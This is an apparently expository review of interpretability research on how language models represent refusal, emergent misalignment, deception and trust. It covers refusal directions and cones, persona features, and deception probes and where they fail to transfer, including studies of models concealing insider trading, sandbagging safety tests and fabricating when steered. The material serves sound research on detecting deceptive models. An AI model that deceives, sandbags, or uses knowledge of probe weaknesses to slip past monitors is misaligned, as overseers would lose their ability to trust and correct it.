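| Message | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Score along the direction |
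|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Thank-you note B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Complaint A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Complaint B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5.7 |

The complaints average (3.5, 3.5, 2) and the thank-you notes average (1.5, 1.5, 1), so the difference is (2, 2, 1). Its length is √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3. A message's score is its activations multiplied by 2, 2 and 1, added together and divided by 3. Complaint A scores (10 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 5.

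The scores clearly separate the two groups, but no single activation does. Activation 1, for example, is higher for thank-you note B than for complaint B. The participation ratio of (2, 2, 1) is 25/9, or 2.8, so the concept is spread over nearly all three activations even though it has only one dimension. A real model has far more activations, so a concept can be spread much more widely. A direction at a random angle through the 4,096 numbers of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has a participation ratio of about 2,600, computed on absolute values.

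The same vector can be used for steering. Adding (2, 2, 1) to the activations for thank-you note A gives (2, 5, 3), the activations for complaint B. Real activations never match this exactly, so researchers have to test whether steering works.

### Refusal, and how it differs from harmfulness

Refusal is the best-studied case. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. The researchers found the direction by taking the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they added it to one model's activations, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Later studies support the finding that one direction can control refusal, but they have also found other directions that can do so.

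They also suggest that the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions mixes two concepts. In Llama 2, the cosine between Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. That is small, though larger than random directions in such a large space would normally give.

Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a request could cause harm. Models normally answered "Certainly" for a dangerous request, but steering them towards refusal changed the answer to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, steering along it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

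A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallow level by producing words that models use to refuse. The name "refusal direction" may therefore overstate what the direction does, but the evidence that it differs from harmfulness still holds.

Further evidence comes from models that don't refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that a linear readout could separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models from four families. They included models without chat training and models altered to stop refusing. A hundred labelled harmful requests and a hundred harmless ones were enough to fit the direction.

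Harmfulness probably has more than one dimension. Zhao and colleagues found that its direction can vary by type of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* tracked the directions for different types of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B and found that they share a structured space without converging on one direction. According to *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025), these directions fit into a space with few dimensions, dominated by one direction.

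### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is too vague to answer or requires abilities the model lacks. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Different samples of the same kind gave directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

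The directions for two kinds of refusal can have a cosine of 0.5 even if the two kinds share no structure, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless requests. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for harmless requests are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions are 60 degrees apart and their cosine is 0.5. Better evidence of shared structure is that directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled directions for vague or impossible requests.

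Steering along any of the directions increased refusals. At the highest strength, Gemma refused roughly 90 percent or more of both harmful and harmless requests, whichever direction was used. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob, but differences between directions can't be seen when the model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength, all 11 directions produced refusals on 91 to 99 percent of harmful requests, but on anywhere from 38 to 82 percent of harmless ones. The directions therefore have the same kind of effect, but at a given strength some cause far more unnecessary refusals than others.

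The style of refusal also depended on the direction. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for refusing incomplete requests replied that it couldn't understand the question. When steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. In Gemma, every refusal produced with this second direction cited the model's own limits. The link between direction and style was weaker in the Llama and Qwen models.

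To explain the common effect, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, were in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. The 11 lists together contained only about 1,200 different features, which makes this overlap less impressive, but random lists of 1,000 from those 1,200 would have only about 160 in common. All 11 rankings used the same pool of harmless requests, which probably accounts for some of the remaining overlap.

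Far fewer features were enough for steering. Steering with the average direction of ten top features increased refusals, while random sets of ten had much weaker effects. So refusal involves one direction, ten features or almost 900, depending on whether one counts what is enough to trigger it or what different kinds of refusal have in common. A single direction also doesn't account for all refusals. After Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were vague, impossible or addressed to it as a person.

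### Concept cones

Instead of comparing averages, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions that control refusal. They found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. To define one, take *N* perpendicular directions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ and form every combination

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ,

where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. If every such *r* controls refusal, the combinations form an *N*-dimensional refusal cone. In two dimensions, a cone is the quarter of a sheet of paper between "right" and "up", and in three it is the space in the corner of a room. Negative amounts are excluded because moving backwards along a direction would work against refusal.

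Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions rose, the weakest samples became less effective, and this decline began at fewer dimensions in smaller models. Five is therefore an approximate count, and they can't rule out regions that their search missed.

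A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five mechanisms. Imagine an alarm that sounds when the sum of two activations, *a* + *b*, exceeds 4:

| Starting point (*a*, *b*) | Change | New sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | add 5 to *a* | 5 | starts |
| (0, 0) | add 5 to *b* | 5 | starts |
| (3, 3) | set *a* to 0 | 3 | stops |
| (3, 3) | set *b* to 0 | 3 | stops |

The directions *a* and *b* are perpendicular. Each passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity, as does every direction between them, even though the alarm has only one mechanism, the sum.

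Perpendicular directions can also influence each other in a network's later layers, because those layers are not linear. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in the later layers. They therefore propose a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer.

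They found several refusal directions that came close to this standard, although each additional one tended to have a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. This is better evidence for multiple mechanisms than the cones are. However, every search used the same target answers, which the researchers had generated with a difference-of-means direction. The searches may have found several ways to produce the same outcome rather than the different reasons a model refuses.

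### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Directions may also explain emergent misalignment, which Orgad and colleagues reduced by pruning weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause in the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

They fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers, each set from one area such as health, law or car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations on 44 test prompts before and after training. They ran a steering test on the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most. Ten stood out for making the original model misaligned without making too many of its answers incoherent.

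The strongest of the ten responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Among the models they examined, the increase in the feature's activation during fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

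Different features led to different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Several of the other eight also relate to sarcasm. The ten directions resemble each other more than random features do, so they may span fewer than ten dimensions. Ten is a tiny share of the 2.1 million features, but thousands of neurons may contribute to each feature's direction.

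If fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already has, separately trained models should change in similar ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5 14B. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from how the speaker was described. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four subject areas. The sets of directions from different areas had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets.

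Models fine-tuned separately on bad advice also shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the baseline. When Nadaf blocked the persona directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

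These results suggest that a few directions can be necessary and sufficient for emergent misalignment, at least in this model. But the model with those directions blocked also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, whereas Orgad and colleagues' pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour in theirs. The persona directions therefore affect more than whether misalignment spreads to new topics.

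Superposition is one explanation for that spread. If features for bad advice and features for harmful behaviour point in similar directions, training that strengthens one group also strengthens the other. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful features were closer to bad-advice features than to features from training data that didn't cause misalignment. Filtering out the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5 percent.

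Researchers can also trace a direction back to the components that write it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, each on a different kind of bad advice, and computed a misalignment direction for each. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned version into the original model and measured how far the stream moved along the direction. Of 368 candidate heads, three of the top five were the same in all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each fine-tuned version with those from the original model.

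| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Copying the five heads together into the original model reproduced about a fifth of the shift along the direction for medical advice and about half for the other two, so other components must supply the rest. The replacement test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

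*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises broader doubts about emergent misalignment, reporting only limited evidence that it has stable internal signatures. A few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but differences in answer length largely explained the cure. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Such differences are less likely to affect how Nadaf finds the directions, because the model reads identical answers, but the later fine-tuning could still depend on details of the data such as answer length.

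### Is one dimension built into the method?

Subtracting one group's average activation from another's always gives exactly one direction, even if the groups are random halves of the same set of prompts. Finding a difference-of-means direction is therefore no evidence that a concept has only one dimension.

High accuracy also doesn't show that a concept is a single direction. Suppose complaints about price shift two activations by (4, 0), complaints about delivery shift them by (0, 4), and thank-you notes leave them at (0, 0). With equal numbers of each complaint, the difference of means is (2, 2). Every complaint scores 2.8 along that diagonal and every thank-you note scores 0, so a detector using this one direction is perfect even though complaints occupy two dimensions. A researcher would find the second dimension only by computing a direction for each type of complaint, as Joad and colleagues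 did for types of refusal.

Causal tests on new prompts can fail, which is the usual reply to the charge that the direction is an artefact, and a good one. In the 2024 refusal study, the test instructions didn't overlap with those used to compute the direction, and computing it by subtraction didn't guarantee that it would make a model refuse questions about yoga. Arbitrary interventions of the same kind, such as Nadaf's random directions and the random feature sets of Joad and colleagues, also didn't have the same effect.

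Passing these tests doesn't show that a direction is the only one, since every direction in a refusal cone can pass them. Steering vectors can also have the same effect without pointing in the same direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. It reports that a steering vector computed from one set of questions also worked on another, although the vectors computed from the two sets were not aligned.

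Causal tests also don't establish what the direction represents. The standard contrast compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers, so harm and refusal vary together. Joad and colleagues separated them by comparing harmless requests that the model wrongly refused with harmless requests that it answered. The resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the standard one (cosine about 0.1), but it was less stable across samples. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing the standard direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, so the direction also affects answers unrelated to refusal.

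The evidence is therefore stronger that one direction is enough to control refusal than that refusal has only one dimension. Counting dimensions requires continuing to search after finding the first direction. Boxo and colleagues did this for deceptive arguments and found as many as 100 directions.

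## The view that deception and trust are many things carried by many components

On this view, deception and trust are each a family of behaviours, and a model uses partly different components for each behaviour. A salesman who invents a safety record and a clerk who pretends not to know a password both deceive someone, but the salesman has to make up something plausible, while the clerk only has to say "I don't know". A small set of neurons, weights or directions might therefore carry one kind of deception, but no small set could carry every kind.

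If different kinds of deception rely on different components, a detector trained on one kind should often miss the others, and removing the components behind one kind should leave the others intact. The second prediction failed for harmful text when Orgad and colleagues pruned weights selected for one type of harm and reduced other types too. The studies of deception below mostly test the first prediction, so they show more about where a signal can be read than about which components a model needs to deceive.

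### Removing one direction and training again

To count deception directions, Boxo and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on subjects such as marketing, nutrition and business ethics, reduced each to two options, and had a model write a short persuasive argument for one of them. An argument for the wrong option counted as deceptive. The prompt was otherwise the same for right and wrong options, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting an instruction to lie.

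They trained probes on the activations at the end of each argument, in four Qwen2.5 models and two DeepSeek models that reason step by step. Accuracy was near chance in models with 1.5 billion weights. It reached 70 to 80 percent in the larger ordinary models and passed 90 percent in the larger reasoning model, with 7 billion weights. The probes were most accurate at layers about two-thirds of the way through each model.

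They used iterative nullspace projection to look for more directions. After training a probe, they subtracted from every example whatever lay along the probe's direction, so that the probe scored all examples the same. A new probe trained on what remained had to use a perpendicular direction. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than guessing, which took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-weight Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model and the 14-billion-weight Qwen model.

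### Why the number of rounds is not the number of dimensions

With a better-chosen projection, one round would have been enough. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes can learn nothing about a label if and only if all classes have the same average activation. The "if" direction follows from two facts. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average activation. The usual training losses are also convex, so the average loss over a spread of scores is never lower than the loss at the average score. If the classes share an average activation, no linear probe can therefore achieve a lower loss than one that gives every example the same score.

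Two averages differ along only one line, so one projection can make them equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, the formula reduces to

new *x* = *x* − [*w* · (*x* − *μ*)] *δ*,

where *μ* is the overall average, *δ* is the difference between the class averages, and *w* is the least-squares probe, scaled so that *w* · *δ* = 1. LEACE reads along *w* but subtracts along *δ*. Iterative projection subtracts along the probe's own direction, which can leave the averages unequal.

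In the invented example below, activation 2 is background noise, and activation 1 is the same noise plus a deception signal of 0 or 1. The best probe subtracts activation 2 from activation 1, so *w* is (1, −1), while *δ* is (1, 0).

| Message | Original activations | After removing the probe's direction | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Honest B | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3.5, 3) |
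| Deceptive A | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| Deceptive B | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 3) |

After the probe's direction is removed, a deceptive message still scores higher than an honest one in three of the four possible pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.75. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Iterative projection would need a second round, although there was only one signal. LEACE makes the two classes identical in one step.

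Methods for hiding the same concept can remove very different numbers of dimensions. Belrose and colleagues tried to hide information about 18 parts of speech in BERT, an early language model. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common label. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes.

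So 100 rounds don't imply 100 dimensions of deception. They are evidence against a single activation carrying the signal independently of all the others, because an accurate probe would find that activation in the first round and leave nothing for a second. This evidence is tentative, since noisy estimates of the probe's direction also leave some of the signal behind.

LEACE can't give the right number either, because with a two-way label it removes at most one direction, whatever the label covers. In the earlier example, complaints about price and delivery shift different activations. LEACE would equalize the average activations for complaints and thank-you notes, but a probe could still distinguish the two kinds of complaint.

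"No linear information" also means something narrower here than it seems to. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when both groups have the same average. Suppose every honest message scores 0, and four deceptive ones score 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups average 0, but a deceptive message outranks an honest one 75 percent of the time.

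### Testing probes on a different kind of lie

Training a probe on one kind of lie and testing it on another shows more directly whether deception is one thing. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, where the lies were mainly outright fabrications. They tested the probes on four sets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced. The table gives AUROCs for probes at two-thirds of the depth of Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion weights.

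| What the model lies about | Probe on the answer, trained elsewhere | Probe on a follow-up question, trained elsewhere | Probe on a follow-up question, trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own properties, such as being an AI | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

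Across the two depths tested, the ordinary transferred probe averaged 0.47 and the probes trained on the target data averaged 0.93. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the target-trained probes were applied to different tokens, at the end of an added exchange in which the model answers "No" when asked whether its last response was deceptive. But transferred probes applied to this exchange averaged only 0.41, so the choice of tokens doesn't explain the gap.

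Moustafa and colleagues found that deception probes in Gemma 2 27B did no better on 131,072 sparse autoencoder features than on the original activations. On average, transferred probes scored 0.48 on the features and 0.50 on the activations, and probes trained on the target data scored 0.77 on both. If the autoencoder had isolated a general deception feature, one might expect the transferred probes to improve. But the probes could use all the features at once, so this experiment doesn't test whether a few of them would be enough.

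The averages also hide a large reversal in the last row of the table. The AUROC of 0.13 there means that the probe usually ranked honest answers above lies. Flipping its sign would give 0.87, so the probe did pick up something relevant. Moustafa and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents a fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways.

Wording may be a simpler explanation. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined the same test for Llama 3.3 70B, where 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that learned to associate lies with confident, specific claims would rank such denials as honest.

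To control for wording, they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. A direction computed from deceptive and honest role-play had looked useful on the full set, but on these replies it did no better than random directions. The same was true in Qwen, though one version of the role-play direction did better in Mistral.

Al Zami and colleagues then built a knowledge direction by placing the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, and taking the difference in average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. A false denial may therefore have no deception signal beyond the model's knowledge of the answer. That would fit the proposal to look for the abilities deception draws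 on, such as knowing the answer and adopting a deceptive role.

### How many kinds of deception there are

If there are many types of deception, we need to know how many require separate detectors. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used an older taxonomy of 16 types, including bluffs, white lies, forgery and concealment. They paired the same factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive in a particular way, and trained a probe on each pair of instructions. They left out each statement's last five tokens to keep the probe from simply checking whether the statement was true.

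Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 percent. The instructions differed in both phrasing and type of deception, so not all of the 70.6 percent reflects the type. One example suggests that the type can matter. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully confirmed that the company had known about a software problem. The probe trained on generic instructions flagged this as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions for overt lies did not.

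On ten sets of more realistic deception, the generic probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each set raised the average to 0.797. The 0.797 average is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score. When they chose a probe using half of a set and tested on the other half, that probe scored highest again 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. On artificial examples of each type, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three probes for its type in only eight.

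The scores of the 16 probes also fell into four groups, with six, six, three and one members. One group included white lies, exaggeration and forgery, and another included bluffs and concealment. Natarajan and colleagues therefore have evidence for several kinds of deception in this model, but fewer than the taxonomy lists. Another grouping method could give a different number.

Most of these experiments use prompts that instruct the model to deceive, but a deployed model would more often deceive without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts instructed the model to fabricate or omit information, and others only gave it an incentive to do so. In the activations for the model's replies, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication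 and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

Probes that only had to separate honest from deceptive replies transferred well between spontaneous and instructed deception. Those trained on spontaneous deception were 98 percent accurate on instructed deception, and those trained on instructed deception were at most 89 percent accurate on spontaneous deception. Probes were much worse at identifying the type of deception. One trained on instructed examples correctly labelled 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions. Whether deception in the two settings looks like one thing or several therefore depends on how fine a distinction the probe has to make.

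Steering showed that directions can have similar effects without being similar, as with refusal cones. At the last token of the prompt, the directions for the two settings were almost perpendicular in the layer Luikham used for comparison, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.01. The best directions for steering came from the same token but somewhat earlier layers, and they worked across settings. On prompts that only gave an incentive, adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46.

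Low cosines are weak evidence of separate codes for another reason. Suppose two probes have the coefficients (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their cosine is −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. But if activation 2 is the same for every text, both probes rank the texts identically. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with the Mahalanobis cosine,

*a*ᵀΣ*b* ÷ √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*),

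where *a* and *b* are the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary and vary together. In the example it equals 1. Across pairs of truth and lying datasets, this measure explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

### Poor training data as an alternative explanation

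A probe can fail on new lies even if the model has a general deception direction. With fewer examples than activations, many directions fit the training data equally well, and the one that training finds may depend on chance patterns in the data. If so, the failure is a fault of the probe and doesn't show that the model's representation of deception is scattered.

Some probes do transfer well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. Their AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. However, when Natarajan and colleagues used the same default instructions to train a probe on Gemma 2 9B, it scored only 0.52 on deliberate underperformance. The difference in model size may partly explain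 the gap.

Good transfer can also mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject, such as geography, perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science or history. All the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have detected the template rather than the lying.

Ying and colleagues make the best case for the reply. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but performed near chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction existed even though training on one kind at a time had not found it.

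But a direction that works for all of its training data can be a sum of separate directions, like the diagonal that detected both price and delivery complaints. Ying and colleagues accept this possibility. After removing the general directions, they still found others that worked for only one kind of truth, and they conclude that general, partly shared and specific directions coexist.

The steering experiment in Llama 3.1 8B gives some reason to think the specific directions matter more in the model than the general one. On factual questions, most of the specific directions increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, while the general direction reduced it. The effects were small, and the general direction also included sycophancy, which the questions didn't test.

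A harder test of the reply is whether varied training data helps detect a kind of lie that was not in the data. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies from open models in 12 settings, including false claims of inability and made-up explanations for an answer. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether a response was a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, and combining more datasets didn't help. The detectors transferred between lies that were similar on the surface. For example, a detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't handle ASCII art also worked when a model hid its skill at chess.

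The labels are a weak point in this experiment. A second check by another model changed about a quarter of them, and Hopkins and colleagues suspect that some sycophantic answers were reflexes rather than lies. They also trained the models to report lies, which is a different task from reading activations with a probe. Training can't teach a model to report why it chose an answer if the model has no access to the reason.

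Results from activation probes are more favourable to the reply. For Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on all but one of their datasets and tested it on the one left out. The probe averaged about 0.92, but only when false denials of hazardous knowledge were excluded. A probe trained on varied data can therefore find a signal that many kinds of lie share, at least in a large model, but it still misses some kinds. That supports a weaker version of the view, in which deception has a common part and several specific ones.

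Training may also affect how separately a model represents different kinds of deception. Probes trained on other kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version of Llama 70B without chat training, but 0.62 in the chat model. Ying and colleagues found the same pattern in the other Llama models and in Qwen. Chat training seems to move sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods, so the number of things that "deception" covers inside a model may change with training.

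### Trust

There is much less evidence on trust, and the studies measure different things. Yeo and colleagues studied whether readers find a text trustworthy. They probed every attention head in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and the probes on the best heads were only 62 to 67 percent accurate.

Part of that accuracy could be luck. The probes had about 280 test stories. If both labels were equally common, a guesser would typically score within about 3 points of 50 percent, but the luckiest of 1,024 independent guessers would score about 60 percent. The best Qwen head scored 61.8 percent, which is hardly better.

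In Llama, heads from early to late layers responded differently to high-trust and low-trust stories. In Qwen, the differences were mostly in the last layers, and in Mistral they ran from the middle to the end. Fine-tuning on the trust ratings made the differences clearer, but they stayed in the same layers. This looks like a concept spread over many heads, but the heads could also be repeating one signal they read from the residual stream. Probes on the residual stream did at least as well as probes on the heads, which fits either explanation.

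Yeo and colleagues also found that the writers' own sense of fairness, certainty and responsibility, which psychologists connect with trust, was among the easiest things to read from the same activations. If the models build trust out of such judgements, trust would be a family of concepts, as this view suggests. But separate probes can all succeed without sharing any directions, so the result doesn't show that trust is made of these parts.

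*Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-J-6B represents one person's trust in another. The researchers generated one-line stories about two software engineers, Katherine and Alice, in which Katherine either trusts Alice or doesn't. They computed a difference-of-means vector for trust from the model's activations on these stories, then did the same for concepts that psychologists and computer scientists associate with trust.

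| Concept | Cosine with trust |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.92 |
| Competence | 0.85 |
| Honesty | 0.74 |
| Integrity | 0.56 |
| Benevolence | −0.14 |
| Willingness to take a risk | −0.85 |

The last two rows don't fit the definition Lasnier and colleagues use, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable and benevolence can justify it. In this model, the trust vector is close to the vectors for being confident and capable, and nearly opposite to the vector for taking a risk to help someone. Some of the high cosines may just reflect the difference between pleasant and unpleasant stories, though that wouldn't explain the result for benevolence.

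The method can't show whether trust is one thing or many, because a difference of means is always a single vector. The researchers also averaged it over all 28 layers, which removes information about which layers carry the signal. They tested only one model, first released in 2021, and did not try steering it with the vector.

Lasnier and colleagues studied an assistant's reliance on its user. This differs enough from a reader's judgement of a review and from Katherine's trust in Alice that a model could represent all three separately. Nobody in these studies trained a probe on one kind of trust and tested it on another, so the claim that trust is many things rests mainly on how trust is defined.

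## Does the answer depend on the units being counted

Researchers can describe the same activity inside a model in terms of neurons, directions or features. How sparse a concept looks depends on which they choose, and some choices are more arbitrary than others.

### Turning the axes

Suppose a concept raises one activation by 1 and leaves a second unchanged, so its direction is (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees but keep the direction fixed, its coordinates become (0.71, 0.71). Its length is still 1, but it now has two nonzero components instead of one, and every index changes. The last column of the table gives the values for a random direction in a space with 4,096 axes, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream.

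| Index (on absolute values) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | Random direction, 4,096 axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share above zero | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Treves-Rolls *a* | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Rescaled *S* | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Kurtosis | −2 | undefined | 0.87 |
| Hoyer | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Gini | 0.5 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 2 | about 2,600 |

Rotating the axes doesn't change the angle between two directions, the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe or the effect of removing a direction from the residual stream. It therefore doesn't change the number of dimensions that refusal occupies, but it can change the number of components that refusal is spread over. Any single direction can lie entirely along one axis or be spread equally over all 4,096, depending on the axes chosen.

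A rotation can give each of several concepts its own axis only if their directions are perpendicular. The three colours that share two neurons are 120 degrees apart, so rotating the axes to line up with green moves them out of line with red. If superposition is common in language models, no choice of axes can make every concept look localized.

### What a random direction scores

To interpret a raw score, we need to know what a random direction would score. The coordinates of a random direction follow a bell curve. If its standard deviation is 1, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or 0.80, and the average square is 1. The Treves-Rolls measure is therefore 0.80² ÷ 1, or 0.64, on absolute values. On squares it is 1² ÷ 3, or 1/3, because the average fourth power is 3. The participation ratio is this measure multiplied by the number of axes, so for the 4,096 axes of Llama's stream it is about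 2,608 on absolute values and 1,365 on squares.

A deception direction spread over 2,600 of Llama's stream axes would therefore be about as spread out as a random direction. Random directions vary little in such a large space, and about 95 percent of them score between 2,565 and 2,650. A score of 2,400 would be clear evidence of some concentration, though the concept would still be spread over more than half of the axes.

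The bell curve is a poor baseline if some axes have much larger activations than others. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, note that a few outlier axes dominate the variance in language models. If one coordinate of a direction is 100 times the typical size of the others, the participation ratio drops from about 2,600 to 800 on absolute values, and from 1,365 to 2 on squares. Any concept measured on those axes could look highly localized just because of the outliers. A fairer baseline is the difference between random halves of the same prompts, because it includes the outlier axes.

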